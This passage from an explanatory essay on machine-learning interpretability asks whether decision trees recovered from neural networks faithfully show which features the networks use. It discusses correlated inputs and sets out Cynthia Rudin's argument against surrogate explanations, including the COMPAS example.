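High agreement does imply shared inputs in this experiment, because every combination of inputs is equally likely. A surrogate that leaves out any feature used by a five-level tree is wrong on at least one input in 32, or 3.1%, so agreement above 96.9% guarantees that no feature is missing. The single 97% result in the last row is what we would expect if the recovered tree lacked one test at the lowest level.

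The guarantee does not hold when features are correlated. Boix-Adserà gives a version of the theorem for any distribution of inputs, but it guarantees only that the recovered tree will rarely disagree with the network on that distribution. Suppose the network uses only the first of two sensors that always give the same reading. A path that tests the second sensor is true for exactly the same inputs as one that tests the first, so the activations predict both equally well. Internal access helps here only if the analyst also feeds in readings that differ, because the activations will then change with the first sensor but not with the second.

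The output also may not depend on a step that the activations encode. The last stage of the method partly addresses this by choosing the tree that matches the outputs, but a direct test would be to alter the activations and see whether the action changes.

It isn't clear how often game-playing or driving policies meet the conditions. The experiments used artificial data, and Boix-Adserà notes that many networks learn functions that no small tree can represent. The braking rule is such a function if each test can use only one feature. Measured quantities like distance would also have to become a series of yes-or-no inputs, such as "under 19 metres" and "under 20 metres", which are highly correlated.

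### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to surrogate explanations in general. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues roughly as follows:

1. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, it would compute the same function, and nobody would need the black box.
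2. So an explanation that people use alongside a black box must differ from it on some inputs.
3. On those inputs the explanation is wrong, and a user who can't tell which inputs they are can't fully trust either model.

Rudin concludes that people should use interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high. She also notes that a surrogate may agree almost perfectly with the original model while using completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age in a more complicated way than the simple model allowed. Race could then help the simple model predict the scores without being an input to COMPAS.

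Exact explanations do exist, however. Logemann and Veith's conversion of small networks into trees matches the network everywhere, and some of Boix-Adserà's recovered trees had no measured errors. Rudin can answer that people should then use the tree and discard the network, which is reasonable if the tree is small enough to read. But the network may still have been necessary for finding the tree, because extracting a rule from a trained network can take much less computation than finding it in data. Boix-Adserà describes this approach as learning first and distilling later.

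A better reply to Rudin is that an explanation doesn't have to describe the whole function. The 50-leaf braking tree on the first sensor is wrong on 1% of inputs, as her argument predicts, but it uses exactly the inputs that the network uses. Once two queries have proved that the first sensor affects braking, that claim has no error rate. Her argument is strongest against a surrogate that people treat as a complete substitute for the network, and much weaker against a single claim tested on the network itself.
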